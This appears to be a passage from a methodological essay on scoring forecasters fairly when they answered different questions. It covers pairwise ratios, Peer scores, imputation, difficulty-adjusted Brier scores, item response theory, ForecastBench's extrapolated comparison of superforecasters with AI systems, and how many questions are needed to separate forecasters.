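Researchers often avoid this problem by first excluding forecasters who answered too few of the questions. *Deep COVID-19 Forecasting for Multiple States with Data Augmentation* (2023) compared only models that had supplied at least 90% of the forecasts, then scored them on the events that all of them had forecast. Such a rule can exclude most forecasters. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (Kim, Ray and Reich, 2024) required more than 90% and kept 10 of 56 models that forecast COVID-19 deaths.

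Comparing forecasters only on questions they all answered can also remove a whole subject, if one specialist skips it. *Handling missing forecasts*, a guide to the scoringutils software package for scoring forecasts, gives an example with four COVID-19 models, one of which forecasts deaths but not cases. Keeping only what all four covered removes every forecast of cases. The guide's looser option keeps anything that three of the four covered, but the models' average scores are then based on different questions again.

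Comparing forecasters only on the questions they all answered is fair if their relative performance would be about the same on the rest. An epidemiologist and a political scientist may share only a few general questions, which leave out what each knows best. In a small group, people could also game the method, since anyone who skips a question removes it from their rivals' records too.

### Comparing people in pairs

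Any two members of a group may share plenty of questions even when the whole group shares none. An auditor can therefore compare two people at a time, using whatever both of them answered, and combine the results. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, describe the procedure. For each pair, divide one person's average score by the other's:

$$\theta_{ij}=\frac{\text{average score of } i \text{ on the questions both answered}}{\text{average score of } j \text{ on the same questions}}$$

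Then combine the ratios for each person with a geometric mean, so that a ratio of 2 against one rival and ½ against another cancel out:

$$\theta_i=\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{M}\theta_{ij}\Big)^{1/M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of forecasters, and $\theta_{ii}$, the comparison with oneself, is 1. Dividing each forecaster's result by that of a simple baseline forecaster makes the numbers easier to read, because a score below 1 then means less error than the baseline. Suppose a baseline forecaster answered all 170 questions, with an average error of 0.055 on the easy ones and 0.22 on the hard ones. A's final score is 1.10 and B's is 0.95, so B ranks higher.

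The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of research teams. It needed this method because the teams started at different times and covered different places. A team that forecast only during quiet weeks would have had small errors even with little skill. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models that submitted forecasts in at least 60% of 79 weeks. The Hub's combined forecast scored 0.61, meaning 39% less error than a baseline that expected deaths to stay at the latest week's level. Ten of the 28 models, including the baseline, scored 1 or more. The researchers acknowledged that the 60% rule might have excluded valuable approaches, but the rankings held up when they changed the threshold.

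Bosse and colleagues advise comparing only forecasters who answered at least half the questions. Two forecasters who each answered more than half must have at least one question in common. But a ratio based on one shared question counts as much in the geometric mean as a ratio based on a hundred, so an auditor should also set a minimum number of shared questions for each pair.

Ratios can also exaggerate tiny differences. Someone who averages 0.002 against a rival's 0.001 gets a ratio of 2, the same as someone who averages 0.4 against 0.2. The method fails if a forecaster has a perfect score of 0, or if some scores are positive and others negative.

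Pairwise comparison corrects for choosing easy questions but not for choosing familiar subjects, as the doctor who forecasts only epidemics does.

### Scoring against everyone who answered

When many people answered each question, it is simpler to subtract their average score on that question from the forecaster's own:

$$R_i=\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{q}\left(B_{iq}-\bar B_q\right)$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of questions that forecaster $i$ answered, $B_{iq}$ is their Brier score on question $q$, and $\bar B_q$ is the average score of everyone who answered it. Suppose that the pool averages 0.055 on easy questions and 0.22 on hard ones. A is 0.005 worse than the pool on 90 easy questions and 0.02 worse on 10 hard ones, which makes A 0.0065 worse overall. B is 0.005 better on 20 easy questions and 0.01 better on 80 hard ones, which makes B 0.009 better overall. The method now correctly ranks B above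 A, using all the forecasts.

Metaculus's Peer score applies the same idea to the log score. If $p_i$ is the probability that forecaster $i$ gave to what happened, and $n$ people answered, then

$$\text{Peer}_i=100\times\Big(\ln p_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\ln p_j\Big)$$

Everyone's Peer scores on a question add up to 0. On whether an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, Yudkowsky's 16% and Christiano's 8% earn Peer scores of +69 and −69 if nobody else takes part. If a third person had forecast 40%, the price on Manifold in early 2022, Yudkowsky would score −11, Christiano −115 and the third person +126. The third forecast moves Yudkowsky from well above average to slightly below it, even though his own forecast is the same.

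Relative scores can rank A and B in the wrong order again if the other forecasters differ in skill between questions. Suppose that the easy questions attracted novices, who averaged 0.065, and the hard ones attracted specialists, who averaged 0.205. A is now 0.001 better than the pool and B is 0.001 worse, although their forecasts haven't changed. A relative score is therefore fair only if the pools on different questions are about equally good. Before trusting a relative score, an auditor should check whether the same people answered both the easy and the hard questions.

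One terrible forecast also raises everyone else's Peer score. If nine people say 80% and a tenth says 0.1%, and the event happens, each of the nine gets +74. Without the tenth person, each would have scored 0.

Someone without access to the individual forecasts can instead compare a person with the crowd's combined forecast, which Murphy suggests as an approximation to the Peer score. This is a harder test, because a combined forecast usually beats most of the people who contributed to it. Metaculus used to score people against the crowd's median, and most of them got negative scores. Someone can therefore score negatively on this test and still be better than the average participant.

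### Counting wins and measuring spread

Relative scores can also ignore the margin of each win. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) compares AI forecasting systems by the share of questions on which each beats each rival, with a tie counting as half a win. No single question can dominate the result, and scores on different scales become comparable. But counting wins is a bad way to judge forecasts of rare disasters. If the true risk is 2% a year, someone who says 0.1% beats someone who says 2% in 98 years out of 100 on average, and each loss counts no more than a win.

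Ranks also measure how consistently a forecaster does well more than how often it does best. Cramer and colleagues ranked the models on every forecast and found that the Hub's combined forecast was in the top half more than 75% of the time but came first less often than any other model.

Another variant divides each person's gap from the average by the spread of scores on that question. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) used it to rank about 2,000 people who had chosen their own questions. Dividing by the spread gives a lot of weight to questions on which nearly everyone agrees. Suppose nine people give an event 2%, one gives it 10%, and it doesn't happen. The dissenter's Brier score is only 0.0096 worse than the others', but it is three standard deviations from the average, the furthest that anyone in a group of ten can be. A person who often gives higher risks than the crowd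 could score very badly on this measure after several years in which the events don't happen.

A forecaster's accuracy is also different from its usefulness to a group. Kim and colleagues measured how much worse a combined forecast became when they removed one model from it. For COVID-19 deaths in Massachusetts in the week ending 25 December 2021, the least accurate of nine models was the most useful, because it was the only one whose forecast was too high. A forecaster with a mediocre relative score may still be worth listening to if everyone else tends to make the same mistake.

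### What people gain by skipping, copying or joining late

Forecasters who know the scoring method can sometimes improve their scores without forecasting any better. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove several results of this kind in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. If a site ranks people by their average Brier score, where lower is better, then anyone averaging 0.10 who gives a probability between 32% and 68% will worsen their average whatever happens, since even a 32% forecast on an event that doesn't happen scores 0.102.

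Scoring against the crowd changes which questions are worth skipping. Forecasters who want the best average should now skip any question on which they expect a smaller lead over the crowd than usual. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows it won't happen, saying 0% gains only 0.005, even on the doubled version of the Brier score. Sempere and Lawsen observed that good forecasters tend to lead the crowd by 0.05 or more, so this perfect forecast would lower a good forecaster's average. The incentive matters for the "superforecaster" title because Good Judgment Inc. recruits from the top 2% of its public site.

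Adding up the relative scores, instead of averaging them, removes the reason to skip but rewards copying. The Brier score of the crowd's average forecast is always better than the crowd's average Brier score, by an amount equal to the variance of the forecasts:

$$(\bar p-o)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}(p_j-o)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}(p_j-\bar p)^2$$

If half the crowd says 20% and half says 60%, a newcomer who copies the 40% average beats the crowd's average Brier score by 0.04 whichever way the question resolves. Someone who knows nothing about a subject can copy the average on every question.

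Metaculus makes copying harder by hiding the crowd's forecast when many tournament questions first open. It ranks tournament entrants by the sum of their Peer scores, with 0 for any question they skipped. Its Peer accuracy ranking averages the scores instead. If someone has fewer than 40 questions, Metaculus adds scores of 0 to bring them up to 40, so that people who got lucky on a few questions don't rank well.

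An auditor can look for copying by checking how far a person's forecasts were from the crowd's on the day they made them. A long record of small departures from the crowd may show good judgement about when to agree, but it is weak evidence of how well the person would forecast without a crowd to consult.

Joining late is less of a problem when the scorer compares forecasts day by day. The early and late forecasters in the earlier 100-day example gave the same probability on every day they overlapped, so a daily comparison rates them equally. Metaculus averages the Peer score over the whole time a question is open, with 0 for the days before someone joins. This can penalise good forecasters for joining late. Suppose someone has averaged +20 on 40 questions, then joins another halfway through and averages +20 from then until it closes. The new question counts as +10, and their overall average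 falls to 19.8. Metaculus has considered weighting each question by the share of its open period for which the person had a forecast in place, which would keep the average at 20.

### Filling in the missing scores

The remaining method is imputation, which means giving people a score for each question they didn't answer. The table includes imputed scores for A's 70 unanswered hard questions and B's 70 unanswered easy ones. These scores are based on the assumptions that 5% of the easy events and 30% of the hard ones happen, and that the worst score on each question averages 0.20 across the easy questions and 0.45 across the hard ones.

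| Score given for an unanswered question | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| None (only answered questions count) | 0.078 | 0.178 |
| Average of the people who answered | 0.136 | 0.127 |
| Worst of the people who answered | 0.231 | 0.187 |
| What always saying 0% would earn | 0.169 | 0.125 |
| What always saying 50% would earn | 0.149 | 0.208 |

The 50% baseline puts A and B in the wrong order because it scores 0.25 on every question, easy or hard. B therefore gets a poor score on 70 questions that almost anyone would have answered well. A sensible baseline has to score better on easy questions than on hard ones.

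The right score to fill in depends on why the forecast is missing, which the scoringutils guide tells users to investigate first. A team may have missed a deadline or never meant to cover the subject. The average score is a reasonable guess for someone who was ill that week, but it is too generous to someone who skipped the questions they found difficult, and it lets below-average forecasters improve their record by not answering. Filling in the worst score removes that advantage, but it assumes that everyone who didn't answer would have done as badly as the worst forecaster who did. It also gives people a strong reason to copy the crowd on questions they know nothing about.

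Giving a missing forecast a baseline score assumes that the forecaster had nothing to add to the baseline. The guide calls this a reasonable default where a suitable baseline exists, but says that choosing one needs more research. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for software that predicts trends in data, substitutes a simple baseline's error whenever a model crashes or runs out of time.

Another option is to score people as if they had agreed with the crowd's median until they made their own forecast. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, an online post that makes many of the same points as Sempere and Lawsen, notes that this penalises people who leave a bad crowd forecast uncorrected. However, this method doesn't reward people for answering first.

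Even a few missing forecasts can change which forecaster ranks first. Kim and colleagues scored their ten COVID-19 models in several ways, using an error measure where lower is better.

| Model | Share of forecasts submitted | Error if missing forecasts are dropped | Error if the worst score replaces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karlen-pypm | 93.6% | 33.1 | 41.2 |
| BPagano-RtDriven | 100% | 40.2 | 40.2 |
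| RobertWalraven-ESG | 91.7% | 50.6 | 49.8 |

Karlen-pypm ranks first if missing forecasts don't count and second if they get the worst score. Its error rises a lot in the second case because the filled-in scores average about 160, nearly five times the average for its own forecasts. The worst score is the harshest way to fill a gap, but it isn't always harsher than leaving the gap. RobertWalraven-ESG does slightly better with the worst scores filled in, presumably because its gaps fell mostly in weeks and places with few deaths, where even the worst model's error was small.

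Kim and colleagues warn that how missing forecasts are handled can change rankings, and say that the field still lacks comprehensive guidelines. Until it has them, I think an auditor should publish the ranking both with and without imputed scores, along with the number of scores imputed. If the two rankings differ, the data aren't good enough to say who is better.

Public figures such as Hanson and Kokotajlo had no list of questions to answer, so an auditor who imputed their missing scores would be inventing most of their record.

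### Choosing a method

| Situation | Method | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A few people who answered mostly the same questions | Keep only the shared questions | How many questions are left, and whether a whole subject has gone |
| Many people who each answered at least half the questions | Pairwise ratios, scaled by a baseline | How many questions each pair shares, and whether any average is close to 0 |
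| Little overlap, but a crowd on every question | Relative Brier score or Peer score | Whether the crowds were equally strong, and whether the person mostly copied them |
| A fixed list, with gaps unrelated to skill | Fill in the average score | Whether the gaps fall on unusually easy or hard questions |
| A fixed list, with gaps that people chose | Fill in a baseline or the worst score | Whether the ranking survives a different choice |
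| Strong forecasters on some questions and weak ones on others | A statistical model of skill and difficulty | Whether enough people answered both kinds |
| Public figures with one or two questions in common | Compare those forecasts directly | Whether they made them at about the same time, and on the same terms |

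## Adjusting for question difficulty with a statistical model

Relative scores can favor a forecaster who answered easy questions against novices over one who answered hard questions against specialists. A statistical model can correct for this by estimating each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty together.

### The two-way model

The simplest such model treats every Brier score as the sum of a forecaster effect, a question effect and noise:

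$$B_{iq}=\alpha_i+\delta_q+\varepsilon_{iq}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is how much worse than average forecaster $i$ tends to score, $\delta_q$ is the score an average forecaster would get on question $q$, and $\varepsilon_{iq}$ is everything else, including luck. Software finds the values of $\alpha_i$ and $\delta_q$ that minimize the sum of the squared $\varepsilon_{iq}$, but an auditor could reach the same answer by repeating a few steps.

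1. Assume that everyone is equally skilled, and take each question's difficulty to be the average score of the people who answered it.
2. Subtract these difficulties from each person's scores. The average of what remains is that person's estimated effect.
3. Estimate each question's difficulty again, but subtract each person's estimated effect from their score before averaging.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

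Stopping after step 2 gives the relative Brier score. The later rounds adjust for how skilled the forecasters on each question were, because a question that only specialists answered is harder than their good scores suggest. In the example, A scored 0.005 better than the novices and B scored 0.015 better. Against the specialists, A scored 0.035 worse and B scored 0.005 worse. B is ahead of A by 0.01 in the first comparison and 0.03 in the second, and the model's estimate of B's lead falls between the two.

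A question that only one person answered gives the model no information about skill, because the model can set that question's difficulty to fit the single score exactly. If A and B were the only two forecasters, the model would put B ahead by 0.017, the same gap as comparing their average scores on the 30 questions they both answered. The model improves on that simpler method by also using the other forecasters' scores.

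### Chains of shared questions

The model can compare two people who answered none of the same questions, as long as other forecasters link them. Suppose an economist scores 0.02 worse than a generalist on 50 questions that both answered, and a diplomat scores 0.01 better than the same generalist on 50 other questions. The model puts the diplomat 0.03 ahead of the economist.

If two groups of forecasters have no questions in common, the data can't show whether one group scored worse because its forecasters were weaker or its questions were harder. Suppose ten people answered one set of questions and ten others answered another set. The model would fit every score equally well after adding 0.05 to the effect of each person in the first group and subtracting 0.05 from the difficulty of each of their questions. Software may still print a ranking of all twenty people, so an auditor should check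 that the groups overlap before using it.

A long chain is also less reliable than a short one. If each link has a standard error of 0.01, a comparison through one intermediary has a standard error of about 0.014, and a comparison through three has 0.02. Several separate chains between the same two people reduce the error.

Each link also relies on the intermediary being equally skilled on both sets of questions. If the generalist was tired during the diplomat's 50 questions and scored 0.02 worse than usual, the model attributes the difference to harder questions and gives the diplomat 0.02 of undeserved credit.

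### ForecastBench's adjusted score

ForecastBench needs such a method because it issues new questions every two weeks, so systems that joined at different times have answered different questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future*, introduced a "difficulty-adjusted Brier score", which subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty, $\gamma_q$, from the forecaster's Brier score and averages the results:

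$$\text{Adjusted}_i=\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_q\left(B_{iq}-\gamma_q\right)$$

For questions generated from data series, such as share prices or counts of riots, $\gamma_q$ comes from the two-way model. For questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, it is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the market price was 70% for an event that happened, the question's difficulty is 0.09, and a forecaster who said 80% has an adjusted score of 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. If the market price was 95%, the difficulty is 0.0025, so even a perfect forecast can beat the market by only that much.

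Using the market's price removes the need for a chain, because the market has a forecast on every question, and it also keeps old scores fixed. Dominus compared ForecastBench's two main leaderboards over five days in August 2026. The estimated difficulty of all 2,987 questions changed on the leaderboard that uses the two-way model for market questions, because each new result shifts every estimate a little, but none changed on the tournament leaderboard, which uses market prices.

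According to Dominus, the Forecasting Research Institute tested the adjusted score on simulated forecasters, whose true skill it knew. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's ordering of the forecasters and their true order, where 1 means the method ranked everyone correctly.

| Method | Rank correlation with true skill |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
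| Skill score (improvement on a reference forecast) | 0.78 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 |

This is a large improvement on the raw score, but the institute chose the scenarios as well as the method, and real forecasters may not behave like simulated ones. The adjustment is neutral only if a forecaster's lead over the market is the same on easy and hard questions, and Dominus found that for real forecasters it isn't. In 423,396 real forecasts, when the market's Brier score on a question was 0.10 worse, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 worse. Subtracting the full 0.10 over-corrects by about 0.033, which is nearly twice the 0.0173 by which the superforecasters beat the market. As a result, forecasters who happened to get questions that the market found hard look better than they are.

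Strong forecasters showed much less of this pattern than average ones. When Dominus corrected the superforecasters' score for their mix of questions, it changed only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The bias could still matter for a weaker forecaster with an unusual set of questions.

The published number adds two more steps. ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all the questions back to the adjusted score, then converts the result to the "Brier Index", which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as:

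$$\text{Index}=100\times\left(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right)$$

Always forecasting 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. The post originally described the index as strictly proper, but a reader pointed out that taking a square root breaks this property, and the Forecasting Research Institute agreed. On a single event with a 70% chance, an honest forecast has an expected index of 58 and a forecast of 100% has an expected index of 70. Over hundreds of questions, the gain from exaggerating almost disappears. The institute says the square root doesn't affect the ranking, which is the same as ranking by the Brier score.

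The choice of scale can still change conclusions about trends. Kučinskas and colleagues estimated when AI would match superforecasters by extending a straight line through the best AI systems' past scores. The same forecasts gave a date of March 2027 on the Brier score and May 2027 on the index.

### Item response theory

The two-way model treats every question as equally informative about skill. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for marking exams, drops that assumption. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that a person answers a question correctly is

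$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the person's skill, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong people from weak ones. Take two questions with $b=0$. On the one with $a=2$, someone of average skill ($\theta=0$) has a 50% chance of being right and someone with $\theta=1$ has an 88% chance. On the one with $a=0.3$, the chances are 50% and 57%, so a right answer to that question is very weak evidence of skill.

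Probability forecasts aren't simply right or wrong, so Bo and colleagues adapted the model. They rounded each forecast to 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, and modelled how likely a person of given skill was to earn each of the six possible Brier scores. Under their model, a person's estimated skill depends on the sum of their Brier scores, each weighted by the question's discrimination.

In the Good Judgment Project data, discrimination averaged 2.29 and ranged from 0.04 to 10.43, so the most informative question counted about 260 times as much as the least informative. The 22 questions that the model fit worst, including many where the status quo had changed, averaged 0.3. Bo and colleagues see this as a strength, since a surprise that nobody could have foreseen shows little about who is skilled. But the weighting also gives little credit to the occasional person who does foresee a surprise.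 An auditor who cares about unprecedented events should look at the poorly fitted questions separately.

Bo and colleagues first fitted the model to 241 forecasters and 157 yes/no questions from September 2011 to July 2014. The forecasters were the project's most committed participants. Each had answered at least 127 of the questions, and 91 were superforecasters. Because 130 of the 241 also made forecasts in the tournament's fourth year, Bo and colleagues could test which measure from the first three years best predicted later results.

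| Measure from years 1–3 | Variation in fourth-year Brier scores explained | Variation in number of questions answered explained |
|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues' skill estimate | 39% | 10% |
| Average Brier score | 37% | 4% |
| Skill estimate from an earlier model, by Merkle and others (2016) | 7% | 6% |
| All three together | 42% | 12% |

The model beat the simple average by only two percentage points. That is about what one should expect, because these people had answered nearly all the same questions, so there was little difference in difficulty to correct. The test shows that the weighting does no harm on full records, but not how much the model helps with patchy records, where the adjustment matters most.

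Bo and colleagues then fitted the model to a less complete set of 393 forecasters and 244 questions, with about 40% of the forecasts missing. For the 205 people in both sets, the two skill estimates had a correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.93 for the questions' difficulty but only 0.70 for their discrimination, which suggests caution about the exact weights.

They also simulated 300 forecasters and deleted up to 80% of the forecasts. The correlation between estimated and true skill was 0.97 with nothing deleted and still 0.88 with 80% deleted at random. This is encouraging, but the simulated forecasts came from the model itself, so the simulation could not test whether the model's assumptions are wrong.

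I think the paper goes too far in claiming that item response theory can compare financial analysts who cover only car makers with others who cover only telecoms. With no shared companies and no analysts who link the two groups, the model can compare them only by assuming that skill has the same distribution in both. If the telecom analysts are in fact better, the model will treat telecom companies as easier to predict.

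### Questions that get easier with time

Bo and colleagues gave each question a single difficulty, so their model still flatters people who join late, a problem the authors left for later work. The 2016 model by Merkle and others does include time. It works with the probability that a person gave to the actual outcome, converted to a scale without limits, and makes the question's easiness depend on $t$, the number of days left:

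$$\text{easiness}_q(t)=b_{0q}+\left(b_{1q}-b_{0q}\right)e^{-b_2t}$$

Easiness is $b_{0q}$ when the outcome is very far off and rises to $b_{1q}$ on the last day, at a speed set by $b_2$. If a question has $b_{0q}=0.2$, $b_{1q}=1.5$ and $b_2=0.02$, an average forecaster would give the right answer about a 65% chance with 100 days left and about a 90% chance with 10 days left. Giving the right answer an 80% chance is therefore better than average with 100 days left but worse than average with 10 days left.

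The formula uses the same $b_2$ for every question, so it assumes that all questions become easier at the same rate. This assumption fits badly when an event that looked certain not to happen occurs just before the deadline, because the late forecasts are then worse than the early ones. The model also isn't built around the Brier score, which probably explains part of its weak performance in the table above.

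### Superforecasters from 2024 against AI systems from 2026

ForecastBench's comparison of superforecasters with current AI systems is a hard test of difficulty adjustment. Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days in July 2024 and gave each one 20 random questions from a set of 200. AI models answered the same 200 questions, so that comparison needed no adjustment. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122.

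The superforecasters have not taken part since, while new AI systems answer new questions. By autumn 2025 the best model was GPT-4.5, with an adjusted score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and had answered none of the superforecasters' questions. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was therefore "fully extrapolated through intermediate models", meaning older models that had answered both early and later questions.

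An older model is a questionable intermediary because its knowledge goes out of date. If its forecasts get worse each month, the two-way model will overestimate the difficulty of later questions and overrate newer systems. ForecastBench now excludes a model from the difficulty estimates once more than a year has passed since the end of its training data, presumably for this reason.

On market questions, forecasts from 2024 and 2026 are compared by measuring both against market prices. This comparison is fair only if prices were about equally accurate in both years for questions of a given kind. If AI systems have made markets more accurate since 2024, beating the market by the same margin now takes more skill, and the adjusted scores underrate the newest systems.

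Superforecasters still led clearly in April 2026, when Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported an index of 80.3 for them on market questions and 75.8 for the nearest AI system. It warned that the comparison was extrapolated. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading system, from Cassi AI, had overtaken superforecasters on market questions and that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them overall.

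The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. High p-values don't prove equal accuracy, because a test on limited data can miss a real difference. The institute acknowledged this and called the results more consistent with parity than with AI being better. It also said that its extrapolation grows less reliable over time.

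Dominus's figures for market questions are highly uncertain. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 and the superforecasters' was −0.0173, a gap of 0.0047. Each figure has a 95% interval about 0.034 wide, so the gap is only about 0.4 times its standard error. The superforecasters' figure is based on 57 resolved questions, which together have the same weight in their overall score as their 521 results on data-series questions.

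### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and companies, replied a week later in *Not So Fast*. The company calls the comparison a race in which the humans left the track two years ago. It argues that the superforecasters worked "largely alone, with minimal updating", that AI systems may be copying market prices, and that many of the questions are unlike those its clients ask.

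The claim that the superforecasters worked largely alone is only half right, because Karger and colleagues write that about halfway through the nine days, participants could see one another's forecasts and reasons and discuss every question. But Good Judgment is probably right that its usual method would do better. It normally puts 16 or more superforecasters on a question, with red teams and continual updates, whereas ForecastBench averaged eight per question. The AI systems also gave their forecasts only once, so the lack of updating hurt both sides. The institute therefore compared AI with the median of about eight superforecasters after a few days' work, which is less than the best that superforecasters can do.

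Good evidence supported the objection about copying. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, and one of them wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". Dominus calculated that anyone who submitted the ten-day-old price they were shown would have an index of about 70.9 on market questions in August 2026. Submitting the market price from the due date would score about 72.3. Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, so copying alone doesn't explain either result.

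Most other systems added no information beyond the market price. Of the 527 sets of forecasts that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi and the superforecasters were significantly better without that correction. Dominus argues that it is fair to test them without it because other people had already singled them out.

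Good Judgment's complaint about the questions limits what we can conclude from parity, though it doesn't make the comparison unfair. Good Judgment's examples of "market" questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. A forecaster who is excellent at such questions may not be good at judging a new political crisis.

### A falling score with unchanged forecasts

The superforecasters' published index on market questions fell between April and August 2026, although their forecasts had not changed, because the calculation adds back the average difficulty of all the questions. The table shows the adjusted scores, calculated from the published figures. A negative score means better than the market.

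| Market questions | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty added back | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Superforecasters' published index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Best AI system's adjusted score | +0.002 | −0.022 |
| Best AI system's published index | 75.8 | 76.6 |

The humans' performance stayed the same, while the best AI system went from slightly worse than the market to clearly better. The published index makes it look as if the humans got much worse and AI barely improved. Dominus recommends quoting the adjusted score, which is the better number for an auditor to record.

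The size of a lead on the index depends on the date. The superforecasters' lead over the market's own due-date price shrank from 4.0 index points in April to 3.3 in August, although the forecasts and the adjusted score had not changed. The index takes a square root, so a fixed gap in Brier scores becomes a smaller lead when the scores are worse.

A new round with superforecasters would settle more than further adjustment could, and the institute announced one for autumn 2026. No results appear to be public as of early December. On 19 November Alexander, who had recently talked to people at the institute, still cited the July report as the evidence that AI matches top humans on ForecastBench. Good Judgment fears that the results of another single round would also become outdated, and would prefer a continuing contest with updates.

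Metaculus runs a contest that needs no extrapolation, because humans and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. The humans' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Good Judgment replied that the professionals win these contests "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but not in 2026. The contest uses different humans, questions and scoring from ForecastBench, and its result is also near-parity, which makes the ForecastBench result easier to believe despite that result's weak link to 2024.

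### Subjects and skipped questions

Adjusting for question difficulty cannot reduce several kinds of skill to one, yet both the two-way model and Bo and colleagues' model give each person a single skill number. In the earlier example, the diplomat beat the generalist by 0.01 on questions about diplomacy, and the economist lost to the generalist by 0.02 on questions about the economy, so the diplomat's estimated skill is 0.03 better than the economist's. But the generalist may be very good at economics, and the economist might beat the diplomat on every economic question.

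An auditor can fit the model to each subject separately, but this leaves few questions per subject. If the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions covered six subjects equally, each subject would have nine or ten. Good Judgment says that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on US interest-rate decisions, and that an AI system only matched the market in a test by the Financial Times. Even if both statements are right, superforecasters and AI systems could still be equally accurate on ForecastBench's mixture of subjects.

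Models also fail when people skip a question because they would have done badly on it. Suppose a forecaster would score 0.04 better than the crowd on 50 questions and 0.04 worse on another 50, matching the crowd overall, and can tell in advance which are which. If this person answers only the first 50, every method based on the answered questions will rate them 0.04 better than the crowd. Adjusting for difficulty doesn't correct this, because the skipped questions were no harder for other people.

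Bo and colleagues' simulations don't cover the case where the chance of a missing forecast depends on how the person would have scored on that question, which can't be estimated from the data. In their less random version, the chance depended instead on the person's overall skill, which the model can estimate from the forecasts that remain.

The protection has to come from the design of the contest. ForecastBench assigned questions to its superforecasters at random, which stops them choosing questions that suit them, but they could also volunteer for more. The 39 superforecasters were assigned 20 questions each, which makes 780 forecasts. The 200 questions received an average of eight forecasts each, or about 1,600, so about half of the forecasts were voluntary. This probably did little harm to the comparison, because ForecastBench scored the group's median on all 200 questions. It would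 matter to someone using the same data to rank the 39 individuals, who should compare each person's voluntary and assigned forecasts and use only the assigned ones for anyone who did much better on the questions they had picked.

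## Judging whether a record is long enough

Even a score that adjusts for question difficulty can be mostly luck. A forecaster who leads a rival by 0.02 after 30 questions may be better or may just have been lucky, and it usually takes hundreds of questions to tell which.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose one person gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 45%. If the event happens, the first person's Brier score is better by 0.1425. If it doesn't, the first person's score is worse by 0.1575. Even if the true chance is exactly 60%, the first person's expected lead is only 0.0225, so on a single question the outcome affects the gap between their scores far more than skill does.

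MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, shows how quickly this noise shrinks. On one question, the standard deviation of the gap between two Brier scores is at most the difference between the two forecasts. Over $N$ questions, the standard deviation of the average gap is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt N$. Statisticians usually take a gap seriously once it is 1.96 standard deviations from zero, because chance alone produces one that large only 5% of the time. If the gap varies by $s$ per question and the true gap is $g$, it reaches that threshold when

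$$N=\left(\frac{1.96\,s}{g}\right)^2$$

For two people whose forecasts typically differ by 15 percentage points, $s$ is about 0.15. If the true gap is 0.02, telling them apart takes about 216 independent questions.

Even with 216 questions, the better forecaster passes the test only about half the time, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below the true gap as above it. The last column of the table gives the number of questions needed to pass four times in five.

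| True gap in Brier score | Questions for the gap to reach the threshold | Questions to pass the test 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 35 | 70 |
| 0.02 | 216 | 440 |
| 0.01 | 860 | 1,770 |
| 0.005 | 3,460 | 7,060 |

A Brier score gap of 0.02 is a large difference in skill. It separates someone who knows the true chance of every event from someone who is off by 14 percentage points every time. MacKay calculates that a forecaster who is off by 10 points still has a 16% chance of beating the perfect forecaster over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400.

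MacKay applied the test to a contest he had won, in which members of York's mathematics department forecast the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. He won by 0.002, and he estimates that a margin of about 0.02 would almost certainly identify the best forecaster. The runner-up had simply submitted the bookmakers' odds. MacKay concluded that he had probably been lucky, and that the contest could rank the top 15 to 20 people only to within three to five places.

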